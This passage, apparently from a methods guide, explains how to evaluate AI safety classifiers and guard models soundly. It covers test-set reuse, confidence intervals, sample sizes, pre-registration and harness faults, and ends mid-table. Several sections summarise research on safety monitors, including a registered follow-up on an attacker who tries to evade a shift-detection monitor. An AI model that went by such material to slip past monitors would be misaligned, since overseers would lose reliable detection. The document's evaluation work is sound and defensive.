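The twenty classifiers above existed before anybody opened the test split. For a list fixed in advance, adding candidates costs little. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound, in which the chance that any of k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n) for n test items. With 500 items and a 5% chance of failure, ε is 6.1 points for one classifier, 8.2 for twenty and 10.3 for a thousand. (The bound covers the worst case, so it is much wider than the actual spread at 90%.)

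The bound no longer applies once a team scores a classifier, changes it in response and scores it again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that an ordinary-looking procedure can then badly inflate the holdout score. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set. The analyst then combined 500 of these attributes into a classifier, which scored over 63% on both sets. The holdout score was inflated because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the attributes.

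Blum and Hardt describe a deliberate version. Without reading any prompts, an attacker repeatedly submits random labels for the whole test, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each kept submission agrees with the true labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. With k submissions and n test items, the error grows with √(k/n), whereas the error for a fixed list grows with √((log k)/n). On a 1,000-prompt test, 100 random submissions would produce an apparent accuracy of about 57%, and 1,000 would produce about 71%.

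### Answering fewer questions about the test split

Both papers propose a similar defence, which is to put a program between the analyst and the test labels and let it release as little as possible. Dwork and colleagues call theirs Thresholdout. The analyst has free access to a training set but can reach the holdout set only through queries. A query assigns each item a number from 0 to 1, for instance 1 if a classifier labels the item correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For each query, the program does the following:

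1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller than the threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average plus some noise and subtracts one from a budget B. (The paper's introduction mistakenly has the training average here, but the pseudocode and the proof use the holdout average.)
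5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics that barely depend on any single record. If no answer depends much on any one holdout item, the analyst cannot use the answers to fit those items closely.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − β, all answers up to the m-th query are within τ of the truth, provided that the analyst overfits fewer than B times and the holdout set is large enough. The required size grows only with the logarithm of m, so a large holdout set can support a very large number of queries. But the constants are so large that 20 queries, with a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and B = 5, would require about 23 million holdout items. Twenty fresh splits of 500 would require 10,000. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's values for direct use,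 and the much looser settings in their own experiment still prevented the overfitting.

A guard model may score almost perfectly on its own training data, and step 4 would then soon exhaust the budget. The calibration split would be a better source for the first average, and Dwork and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any source.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It stores the best score so far, and if a new submission beats that score by a set margin, it returns the new score, rounded. Otherwise it returns the old best score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows only about a hundred improvements, which limits how much anyone can learn about the labels. The worst-case error grows with (log k/n)^(1/3). A version without a preset margin requires an improvement of one standard error of the paired differences between the new submission and the previous best.

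The Ladder resisted the majority-vote attack in simulation. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest run by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, it gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard. It is weaker when one person holds several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Its formal guarantee is also too loose to be useful on a small test. With 500 items and 20 submissions, the theorem limits the error to about 39 points at best. Safety teams can still use the design from both papers, because a program that reports scores rarely and coarsely distorts the held-out score less, even where nobody can prove the size of the benefit.

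### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Machine-learning researchers have mostly ignored such advice, and two studies from 2019 examined whether repeated use of test sets had distorted the scores.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could and gathered 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

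Such a drop can occur because researchers fitted their models to the old test set, because the new images are harder, or because the new sample is unlucky. Recht and colleagues used the sample size to rule out bad luck. To separate the other two causes, they compared older and newer models. If tuning on the old test set had caused the drop, the newer models, which had benefited most from that tuning, should have lost the most. They lost the least on CIFAR-10, where the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and one of the weaker ones from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 points on the new ImageNet images, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

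The more likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates, varying only how many human labellers had to agree that an image showed its class. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third. A small change in labelling can therefore move the score more than years of overuse, which matters to anybody who replaces an old safety split with a fresh one. Recht and colleagues also concede that their data cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

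Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder data by comparing scores on two parts of the same test set. Kaggle divides each hidden test set into a public part, which competitors can query throughout the contest, and a private part, which it uses once for the final ranking. The gap between a submission's two scores estimates how much it overfits the public part. Across 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, they found little sign of overfitting, and even among the top submissions the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy. These results led them to question whether limiting test-set reuse makes machine learning more reliable.

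Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing test sets has done so little harm. Researchers may unintentionally behave like the Ladder because they only build on clear improvements, and the models they try may be too alike to exploit the test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) pursues the second explanation.

### Whether a small safety test is as robust

These findings are reassuring about rankings on large tests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) interprets them this way, emphasizing how well the order of the models held up. But a developer who reports 90% detection is claiming an absolute score, and the scores in Recht's study fell by up to 15 points while the order stayed the same.

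The larger difference is test-set size. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) states that the error of an unused test set shrinks with 1/√N and gives little cause for concern because N is typically at least ten thousand. At 500 items, that error is about 4.5 times as large as at 10,000, so selecting the highest score can inflate it much more by chance. Roelofs and colleagues list the public test size for 32 of the Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy. The median is 3,000 items, and only six had 500 or fewer. Two of those six, with 400 and 209 public items, were among the outliers with unusually large gaps, and they named the tiny test sets as the likely cause. With so few items, sampling error alone could produce a large gap, but the score is unreliable whether or not there was overfitting.

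In theory, a test set is harder to overfit when it has many classes, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). ImageNet has 1,000 classes, whereas a safety test usually has two. The same paper examined automated searches for a model's best settings. It found no overtuning in approximately 60% of the runs, but in the rest the search ended with settings that do worse on new data than ones it had already tried. Automated search matters here because a script can rewrite a judge's prompt and rescore it hundreds of times in an afternoon.

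The 2019 studies therefore do not justify reusing a 500-item safety split freely. They do suggest that scoring a few similar versions will probably inflate the result by a point or less, and that checking whether the test prompts resemble real traffic deserves at least as much effort as limiting reuse.

### A held-out set as the gate in an automated loop

Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, describes an unusually well-documented case of repeated use. Regimes is a program that improves an AI agent by editing it. The study tested it on LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. This task does not involve safety classifiers, but the same method could tune a judge's prompt. The program diagnoses the agent's failures on 50 questions, and a language model writes a proposed change, usually to the agent's instructions. If a change helps on those 50 questions, the program tests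 it on a gate of 100 held-out questions and adopts it if accuracy there does not fall.

Two early runs used the same held-out questions. In the first, accuracy rose by 18 points on the 50 tuning questions and by 4 on the held-out ones. In the second, it rose by 8 and 3 points respectively. Nakajima estimates that the agent's answers vary by 2 to 4 points between identical runs, so he treats these gains as evidence only of the direction of change. He then ran the loop on five new random splits.

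| Split | Change in held-out accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Changes adopted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +8 points | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 11 | +6 points | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 23 | +5 points | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.180 |
| 5 | +10 points | 11 | 1 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 101 | +1 point | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1.000 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose outcome changed. On split 5, 12 outcomes changed, 11 in one direction and 1 in the other. If the edits had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely to be in either direction, and a result at least this lopsided would occur with probability 26/4,096, or about 0.6%.

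All five splits come from the same 500 questions, so they are not independent replications. Five random draws of 100 would cover only about 336 different questions. Nakajima therefore calls the pooled count of 43 improvements and 13 losses descriptive, although its nominal p-value is below 0.0001.

He acknowledges that he did not pre-register the tests. After correction for five tests, only split 5 remains significant, and its p-value does not account for the program's use of the same 100 questions in four successive decisions. He proposes scoring the final agent on a third split that neither stage has used.

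He also argues that selection on the held-out questions was weak, because the program wrote 44 changes and only 16 reached a decision at the gate. This is a fair point about picking the best of many changes, but 14 of the 16 passed, which raises doubts about how much the gate filtered out. A useless change that alters 12 answers at random has a 61% chance of passing a gate that rejects only changes that lower the score. On split 101, the measured gain reached 9 points at the third edit to the agent's instructions and had fallen to 1 point after the fifth. According to the paper's abstract, the held-out gate rejected nearly every change to the agent's retrieval scores, but the paper's own counts show that it rejected two of the thirteen. Nine had already failed on the 50 tuning questions. Nakajima now recommends requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping when the gains level off.

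### Intervals for one classifier

Sampling error remains even if a team opens the split only once. For a proportion p observed on n items, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. It behaves better near 0% and 100% than the familiar "plus or minus two standard errors", which can extend below zero. The invented classifier caught 450 of 500 harmful prompts, which gives an interval from 87.1% to 92.3%. Its 25 false alarms among 500 benign prompts give 3.4% to 7.3%.

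The second interval spans fewer percentage points but matters more in use, because among a million mostly benign prompts it means anywhere from about 34,000 to 73,000 false alarms.

Even if the classifier had raised no false alarms on the 500 benign prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n benign prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). Zero false alarms in 500 prompts therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% would still mean about 6,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. To support a rate as low as the 0.05% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured on real traffic, a test would need about 6,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

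### Two classifiers on the same items

Suppose a second classifier catches 460 of the same 500 harmful prompts, or 92%. The two intervals overlap heavily, and the 2-point difference is only 1.1 standard errors if the scores are treated as coming from separate samples. Treating them that way discards useful information, because both classifiers were tested on the same prompts.

Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts depends on the prompts where they disagree. If the new classifier catches 15 prompts that the old one missed and misses 5 that the old one caught, McNemar's test gives p = 0.04. If those counts are 40 and 30, each classifier can still catch the same total as before, but p is about 0.28. Two detection rates are therefore not enough to tell whether one classifier is better, and evaluators should also publish the two disagreement counts.

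Blum and Hardt used a paired test on the photo contest because rival entries failed on many of the same items. Even with this test, only the eighth and ninth of the top ten entries differed significantly from the first after correction for multiple comparisons. Such p-values are not valid for a classifier chosen as the best of twenty on the same items.

### Prompts that share a source

All the intervals so far assume that the items are independent, but harmful prompts often aren't. If an attacker's template gets past the classifier once, it will probably do so again with a different request inside it.

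The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Suppose the 500 harmful prompts come from 25 templates with 20 requests each, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is then 4.8, so the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 104 independent ones. The interval for 90% detection widens from 87.1–92.3% to roughly 83–94%.

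A team that doesn't know ρ can resample whole groups. It draws 25 templates at random with replacement, computes the detection rate on all their prompts, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The method also works when groups differ in size, but it is unreliable with very few groups. Five templates are too few to represent templates in general, however many requests each contains, and writing new templates improves the estimate more than adding requests to old ones.

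### Choosing the sample size

The number of items a team needs depends on the smallest difference that would change its decision. If it would make the same release decision at 88% and 90% detection, it doesn't need enough items to tell them apart. A 95% confidence interval of ±w around a proportion p requires about 3.84 × p(1 − p)/w² items. Comparing two classifiers on the same items, with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% significance level, requires about 7.85 × D/d² items, where D is the share of items on which only one classifier is right.

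| Aim | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Detection rate near 90%, to within 2 points | about 860 harmful |
| Detection rate near 90%, to within 1 point | about 3,460 harmful |
| 90% against 92%, separate samples | about 3,200 harmful for each classifier |
| 90% against 92%, same items, 4% disagreement | about 780 harmful |
| False-alarm rate below 0.1%, with no false alarms observed | about 3,000 benign |

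Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of items needed. The earlier example, with 15 and 5 disagreements on 500 prompts (4%), reached significance with fewer items than a careful plan would have used, and a repeat could easily fail to reach it. If items come in groups, the team has to multiply these numbers by the correction factor given above. It can estimate both that factor and the disagreement rate on the calibration split, without using the test items.

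### Budgets, logs and retirement

The smallest difference that matters to a team also helps it decide how many times to look at the test split. With 500 harmful items, picking the best of five independent classifiers inflates the score by about 1.6 points, so a team that cares about a difference of 2 points should probably stop after five looks. A look is any time somebody learns a result from the test items, including a score on a subset. Reading the individual misses also counts, and it reveals far more than a single score.

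Enforcing the budget is easier if nobody has direct access to the labels. A small program can hold them, score each submission, and log the date, the classifier's version, the hash of the split, who requested the run and why, and the result. The log should include unsuccessful runs so that readers can tell whether a reported score came from one attempt or forty. For routine checks, the program can return only "pass" or "fail" against a fixed threshold. Dwork and colleagues analyse a similar scheme, SparseValidate, which limits both the number of questions and the number of failures it will report.

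The team should also set aside a reserve split at the start, drawn from the same population and with its own hash, but sharing no groups with the main split. It should score the final classifier on the reserve once and report the result, whatever it is. The reserve should be as large as the main split. The difference between scores on two separate sets of 500 has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a 2-point drop from the main split to the reserve does not prove overfitting, but a 6-point drop would be hard to explain by chance.

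A team should retire a split when it has used up the split's budget, when the prompts have become public or entered somebody's training data, or when the traffic the split represents has changed. The team can then use it for calibration or training. If nobody has used the opened reserve's errors to change the classifier, the reserve can become the main split for the next round, and the team collects a new reserve. A team can't count how often others have looked at a public benchmark, so its log is incomplete and the private reserve is the safer source for the reported score.

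## Writing the pre-registration

Even when a log and a budget limit how often a team opens its test split, the team can still change how it scores the results after a single run. It can drop some prompts, merge two labels or switch to a more flattering metric, and each choice may seem reasonable. A pre-registration records these choices before anybody knows which ones would improve the results.

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) adapted the practice from fields such as psychology and medicine to machine learning. They illustrate the need for it with an earlier study of how often social-media users repost a message. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 reposts can be almost 100% accurate, while a model that predicts the number of reposts from the same data explains about 35% of the variation (R²). Accuracy is misleading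 here because few posts reach 10 reposts, and it is misleading for the same reason when harmful prompts are rare.

A researcher who tried both versions might publish the first as a success and discard the second. A held-out test split would not prevent this, because the researcher could choose a version during training and validation and then open the test split only once.

### One record before training and another before testing

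Hofman and colleagues propose a two-phase form. Researchers complete phase A before any training or validation. They record the research question, the outcome and how they will measure it, the features the model may use, how they will build the training and test data, any filtering or transformation, the metrics and the baselines. They may look at the data first, for instance to find missing values, but not yet examine how the features relate to the outcome.

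Researchers complete phase B after they have chosen a model and before they test it. They record the prediction method and how they trained the model, including random seeds, settings and computing budget. They also state whether they have already accessed the test data in any way, list any secondary analyses and report changes to their phase A answers. In the worked example, where the model predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, the researcher reports in phase B that they dropped sex and age as features.

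Some researchers object that registration is too rigid for a field that works by trial and error. The two phases answer most of this objection. Between the phases, a team can try as many models as it likes, and it can change its phase A answers if it reports the change. The only thing it can't do is redefine success after seeing the test result.

An outside evaluator of a finished guard model does no training but may still choose a threshold or prompt wording. In that case, phase A comes before those choices and phase B after them. An evaluator with nothing to tune needs only one record.

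### Six researchers try the form

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning use the form. In 90-minute video sessions, each student tried to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey, with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 predictors. The students had received the training data beforehand with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could see how the answers to each question were distributed but not which predictors went with which outcomes.

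Several students found it hard to commit to a plan. One wanted to register both a classification and a regression. Others struggled to specify how they would fill in missing values, and the interviewers had to remind several to settle on their variables before training. Hofman and colleagues think that, without the form, several students would probably have tried both classification and regression and chosen between them by training performance. One student registered a plan to fill gaps with the mean, later decided that the mode was better, but kept the mean because it was in the plan. The student could have switched, since phase B has a field for such changes.

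The interviewers then asked what the students would do if test accuracy was lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan, and the other three said they would go back to the test data, for example by changing the model's settings and testing again. These three had just completed a form with a question about earlier access to the test data, and two of them had seen benefits in pre-registration.

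The study had no comparison group and was too small to show that registration makes scores more accurate. Its most useful finding is that people can fill in the form without understanding why they should use the test split only once, so a team that registers its plan still needs to restrict access to the test labels.

### Choices to fix for a safety classifier

The form is meant for prediction in general. A safety classifier's registration also needs fields for a reply that contains no verdict and for the result that would count against the claim, and the form has neither.

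The pre-registration must also state the version of the harm policy and a rule that turns every possible verdict into "flagged" or "not flagged". Without such a rule, researchers can count the same verdict in different ways. Qwen3Guard's developers, for example, counted its "controversial" label differently from one benchmark to the next.

The team should read a sample of the test items before registering them. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six language models on four safety benchmarks. He registered 500 items as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but later realised that they were factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention. He replaced them through an addendum after he had begun collecting data, and kept the originals as a control. Reading a couple of dozen items beforehand would probably have revealed the mistake.

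The pre-registration should give the threshold as a number and name the calibration split it came from. If the team reports several metrics, it has to name the primary one and say how it will average over datasets. The metrics entry in the *Titanic* example lists alternatives joined by "OR", which a real registration should not copy. For the invented test, the primary result is the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at one threshold, and F1 and AUC are secondary.

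The rule for scoring unreadable outputs can change the direction of a result. Gringras compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro answering directly with the same model in a scaffold called ReAct, which lets it reason in steps and use simple tools. The scoring program could not read 1.0% of the direct answers and 3.4% of the ReAct answers. The scaffold lowered the model's safety score by 1.6 points when he counted these answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when he left them out. Either rule is defensible, so researchers have to choose one before they see the results.

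The pre-registration also needs a rule for refusals, because a prompted judge may decline to classify an offensive prompt. How refusals are detected matters too. According to Gringras, using a keyword search instead of a language-model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

Exclusion rules should not depend on whether the verdict was right. Gringras collected 62,808 records and analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 he excluded, 2,000 were answers from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 625 were empty. A general rule against records from the wrong model version would cover the first fault, even though nobody could have predicted it in detail.

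A registration should also state which faults trigger a retry, how many retries are allowed and which reply counts. An engineer who reruns only the suspicious-looking misses can inflate the classifier's score, because its correct answers are never retested.

Baselines are another source of bias. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with. The registration should specify each baseline's version, prompt and tuning budget, which should match the budget for the team's own method. If a team tries twenty wordings of its own judge prompt on the calibration split, it should also try twenty for each baseline judge.

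Each additional subgroup analysis raises the chance of a false finding. A team that tests twenty independent subgroups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if no real differences exist. The team can register a few subgroups that matter to the deployment decision and report the rest as exploratory.

Finally, the team should write down what result would count against its claim. Gringras registered a margin of 2 points in either direction, within which he would treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use. ReAct lowered the average score across all models and benchmarks by 0.8 points. This drop was statistically significant, but it fell within the margin, so he could report that it was too small to matter. Without the margin, a researcher could have presented the same number as evidence of harm or of safety.

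### A registration for the invented test

Here is a short registration for the hypothetical classifier. The team files part A in August 2026, before it tunes the classifier and before anyone has sent the prompts that will make up the test.

| Part A | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On single English prompts that users send to the chatbot in September 2026, the classifier catches at least 85% of harmful prompts and flags at most 8% of benign ones. |
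| Labels | Harm policy version 3. Two people label each prompt without seeing any classifier's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. Disputed prompts stay in the test. |
| Test split | 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, one per user account. No account also appears in the training or calibration data. |
| Primary metrics | Detection rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold, each with a 95% Wilson interval. A score above the threshold counts as flagged. |
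| Refusals and unreadable replies | Each counts as a miss on a harmful prompt and as a false alarm on a benign one. The report also gives both rates without these replies. |
| Retries | Up to two after a time-out or server error, with identical settings. The first complete reply counts. |
| Exclusions | No single prompts. If the log shows the wrong classifier version, the team discards the whole run and reports this. |
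| Baseline | One public guard model, named with its version. It gets the same calibration split and the same 20 tuning runs as the classifier. McNemar's test compares the two on the harmful prompts. |
| Subgroups | Detection rate in the four largest harm categories, with intervals. All other breakdowns are exploratory. |
| Supports the claim | At least 441 harmful prompts caught and at most 28 false alarms. |
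| Counts against the claim | At most 409 harmful prompts caught, or at least 52 false alarms. |
| Inconclusive | Any other result. |

The team lodges part B in October, after it has finished tuning and before it runs anything on the test split.

| Part B | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version number and hash of the model file. |
| Threshold | 0.62, set to flag 5% of 1,000 benign calibration prompts. |
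| Test file | SHA-256 hash of the 1,000 prompts with their labels. |
| Earlier access to the test | The labellers have read the prompts. Nobody has run a classifier on them. |
| Harness checks | List of checks and pass marks attached. |
| Planned runs | One. |
| Changes since part A | The calibration split has 1,000 benign prompts instead of 1,200, because the team removed duplicates. |

The counts in part A follow from the Wilson interval. If the classifier catches 441 of 500 harmful prompts, the whole interval lies above 85%, and if it catches 409, the whole interval lies below. For false alarms, the interval lies entirely below 8% at 28 and entirely above it at 52. The invented result of 450 catches and 25 false alarms would therefore support the claim. A result of 430 catches, or 86%, would be inconclusive because a classifier with a true rate below 85% could easily produce it.

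The 85% and 8% thresholds should be based on what the deployment needs, because a team could register a minimum detection rate of 60%, follow its plan exactly and still learn almost nothing.

### Who vouches for the date

Readers need to know that the plan came before the results. A hash alone cannot prove this, because the proof depends on who recorded the hash and when. A team that keeps both the plan and the hash in its own repository could write the plan after the run and enter an earlier date. Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, does not prevent this. It normally takes the date of each saved version from the author's computer, and authors can rewrite the history afterwards.

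Hofman and colleagues describe two websites that provide an independent date, OSF (the Open Science Framework) and AsPredicted. Researchers fill in a form about their hypotheses, exclusions, outcomes and analysis, and the site produces a time-stamped document when they submit it. They can publish the document at once or keep it private until they are ready. Keeping it private helps with the fear, raised by one of the six students, that other people would copy registered ideas.

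Three studies from 2026 were pre-registered in different ways. Gringras filed his plans with OSF. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested monitors that raise an alarm when the distribution of a classifier's scores changes, and registered the plans as commits in a repository that Leong controls. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, studied when a language model can stop reasoning early. They kept a protocol file in their own repository and hashed their set of candidate rules, and they state that they did not deposit the plan with a registry.

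Leong's case shows that a record kept by the researcher can be hard for outsiders to verify. On 27 September 2026, Leong rewrote the repository's history to remove metadata about particular machines, which changed the identifiers of the commits that contained the plans. Leong reports that the plans are identical byte for byte and has published a table linking the old identifiers to the new ones. There is no sign of anything improper, but a reader would need an old copy of the repository to confirm that the plans are unchanged. Mo and colleagues intend to release their protocol when their paper is published, so outsiders have no protocol file to check until then.

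Hofman and colleagues suggest that committing the two forms to a code repository could be a lightweight but effective procedure. It helps an honest team remember what it planned. To convince a sceptical reader, the team should also have somebody outside it record the commit's identifier before the run. Registering the identifier with OSF takes only a few minutes.

An outside registry can also show when a plan changed. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), which economists use for randomised trials, keeps a public log of changes to each entry. For one trial, the log records that the status changed from "in development" to "completed" between versions published on 29 April and 19 June 2026. It also lists an amendment added to the pre-registration, with hashes of the file. These changes give readers reason to ask whether the amendment came before the results.

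Even an independent date can't prove that nobody saw results before the plan was registered. A team could run its classifier in secret, get 90%, and then register a claim of "at least 85%". To hide this, the team would have to lie in writing when it answered the phase B question about earlier access. A log kept by the program that holds the test labels is better evidence. It is safest to test on prompts that did not exist when the team registered, as in the invented example, where part A dates from August and the prompts from September.

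A team could also register several plans privately and reveal only the one that matches its results. Publishing each plan at registration removes most of the temptation to do this.

Pilots are legitimate if they use calibration data and the team discloses them, and they make the plan more realistic. Leong registered a test with a window of 500 scores, although each data stream contained only 300 shifted prompts, and later dropped the test for lack of data. One of the planned attacks took about eight hours per setting. Timing a single run beforehand would have shown that the planned runs would take too long.

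### Reporting departures from the plan

Leong registered a main experiment with 3,600 combinations of classifier, type of shift and other settings, but ran 800 of them. Four follow-up experiments were also smaller than planned.

| Follow-up experiment | Registered | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who also tries to evade the monitor | 100 prompts per setting | 20 prompts per setting |
| Shifts too weak to notice easily | 500 unshifted and 100 shifted streams | 50 unshifted and 20 shifted streams |
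| Mixed everyday traffic | at least 5,000 prompts | 3,768 prompts |
| Attack that rewords a request repeatedly | 100 prompts, 100 rounds each | 30 prompts, 20 rounds each |

Three of the four ran at 20% or less of the registered size, and Leong says readers should treat the results as exploratory. That caution is sensible, since readers often can't tell whether researchers stopped because of cost or because the results already looked good.

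Two other departures are more serious. Leong replaced some of the registered statistical tests, and chose the eight highlighted comparisons in the main experiment after the results were available. Correcting for eight comparisons does not account for the others Leong could have picked. Leong discloses this too, so readers can give those eight comparisons less weight without distrusting the whole study.

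Gringras lists his deviations in a table that compares what he registered with what he did. He added a sixth model and replaced the registered regression model with a simpler one. A configuration error limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 when a model ran inside a scaffold. The study may have lost some data as a result, because 519 of the 625 empty responses had hit the output limit.

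He also registered a second experiment that was supposed to use fresh questions. All 600 questions turned out to be in the main dataset, and he did not run the registered tests, so he describes the results without drawing confirmatory conclusions.

A useful entry in a table of deviations states what the team planned, what it did instead, why, and whether it decided before or after seeing results. Where possible, it also gives the result under the original plan. A team that reports its deviations this way has little reason to fear that registration will commit it to a bad plan.

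### Reporting a plan that fails

Mo and colleagues registered what they would do if no method met their criteria. They studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. To save computation, a program can prompt the model for its current answer at intervals and stop the reasoning once recent answers agree. They defined 3,520 versions of this stopping rule and three gates for accepting one. To pass the strictest gate, a rule could lower accuracy by at most 1 point, had to save at least 10% of the tokens, and had to save some tokens in at least 80% of 18 settings (combinations of model, benchmark and random seed). They promised not to relax the gates and, if no rule passed a gate, to report that as the finding.

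No rule passed any gate on the development data, which was reserved for choosing a rule. On the training data, 478 rules passed the strictest gate, so researchers using only one split could have reported a success.

If nothing passes a gate, the pass marks might also have been impossible to meet. To check this, Mo and colleagues put another stopping method, DEER, which relies on the model's confidence in a trial answer, through the same three gates. DEER passed all three, and at the strictest it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28.2% of the tokens. A hybrid of the two methods met that gate's accuracy and savings limits, but Mo and colleagues left it as a fail because it saved tokens in only 14 of the 18 settings, one short of the 80% requirement.

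The size of the failure depends on how the results are averaged. The registered average gives all 18 settings equal weight, although some contained only six or eight problems. On this average, the best rule within the 1-point accuracy limit saved 0.2% of the tokens. If each problem counts equally, the best such rule saved 9.1%, just under the required 10%. Mo and colleagues report both figures, and no rule passes any gate under either average. But if a rule had saved just over 10% on the second average, the registered average would still have been the primary result.

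Gringras also reported failed predictions. The data confirmed one of his four specific predictions about how scaffolds would affect particular benchmarks. He included TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as a control because he expected no change on it, but one scaffold lowered the score by 19.3 points.

### Findings that nobody planned

Much safety research is exploratory, and a registration written before exploring would contain little. One of the six students worried that an earlier analysis of how transformer networks behave could not have been registered, then realised that it had been exploratory and did not need to be. Such work can go ahead without a registered plan as long as the report labels it as exploratory, and a later registered test can check its findings.

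Gringras's largest effect shows why the label matters. The map-reduce scaffold, which lowered the TruthfulQA score, has the model split a question into parts, answer them in separate calls and combine the answers. In a registered comparison, it lowered the average safety score across all four benchmarks by 7.3 points. While looking for the cause, Gringras noticed that the separate calls rarely received the answer options of multiple-choice questions, so part of the drop might come from the test format.

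He then tested a version that restored the options, using 200 questions and five models. On the project page for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras attributed 40 to 89% of the drop to disruption of the test format rather than a failure of alignment. In the version of the paper dated 1 October 2026, he reports that restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four models and none of it in the fifth, Llama 4. He now says that these comparisons cannot divide the effect into a format part and a reasoning part, because restoring the options also changes the prompt in other ways.

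The registered estimate is 7.3 points in both versions, but its explanation has changed. Anyone who wants to rely on the explanation could register the comparison with restored options and repeat it on new questions.

For the study's "blinded scoring", a program removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced each answer, so that the judge could not favour one of them. This could matter only for the 19.3% of scores that came from a judge. The rest came from a program that matched multiple-choice answers against a key.

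### Checking the report against the plan

One of the six students pointed out that a researcher could register a plan and depart from it unnoticed. Hofman and colleagues agree that registration depends on readers and reviewers who compare the plan with the final report. If nobody does, registration may become an unreliable sign of quality. The comparison can be quick when the plan is short and the deviations are listed in a table, and a colleague who did not work on the test can do it before publication.

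Such a reader would probably have caught a mismatch in the paper by Mo and colleagues. They write in the pre-registration appendix that the strictest gate was empty for DEER as well, but DEER passes it in their results. The detailed tables support the results, so the appendix is probably out of date.

A report can match its plan even when a measurement is faulty. One of Leong's registered conditions placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts. Leong reviewed 20 of these texts and found the harmful passage in the right place in all of them. But the software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters before passing it to the classifiers, so for 200 of the 300 texts they received only the harmless part.

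## How a test harness can fail and still report a normal score

Leong's truncation bug was a silent failure, a fault that raises no error and leaves a plausible score. The classifiers returned a verdict on each shortened text, and the harness compared that verdict with the label for the full text.

Test harnesses are prone to such failures because they report averages, which can hide errors on individual prompts. A fault that affects one test prompt in five may lower a detection rate from 90% to 72%, which still looks normal because many classifiers do detect 72%.

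### Common faults and the scores they produce

The table shows how typical faults affect the invented test of 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. Unless otherwise noted, each fault affects a random fifth of the prompts in each class.

| Fault | Detection | False alarms | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | |
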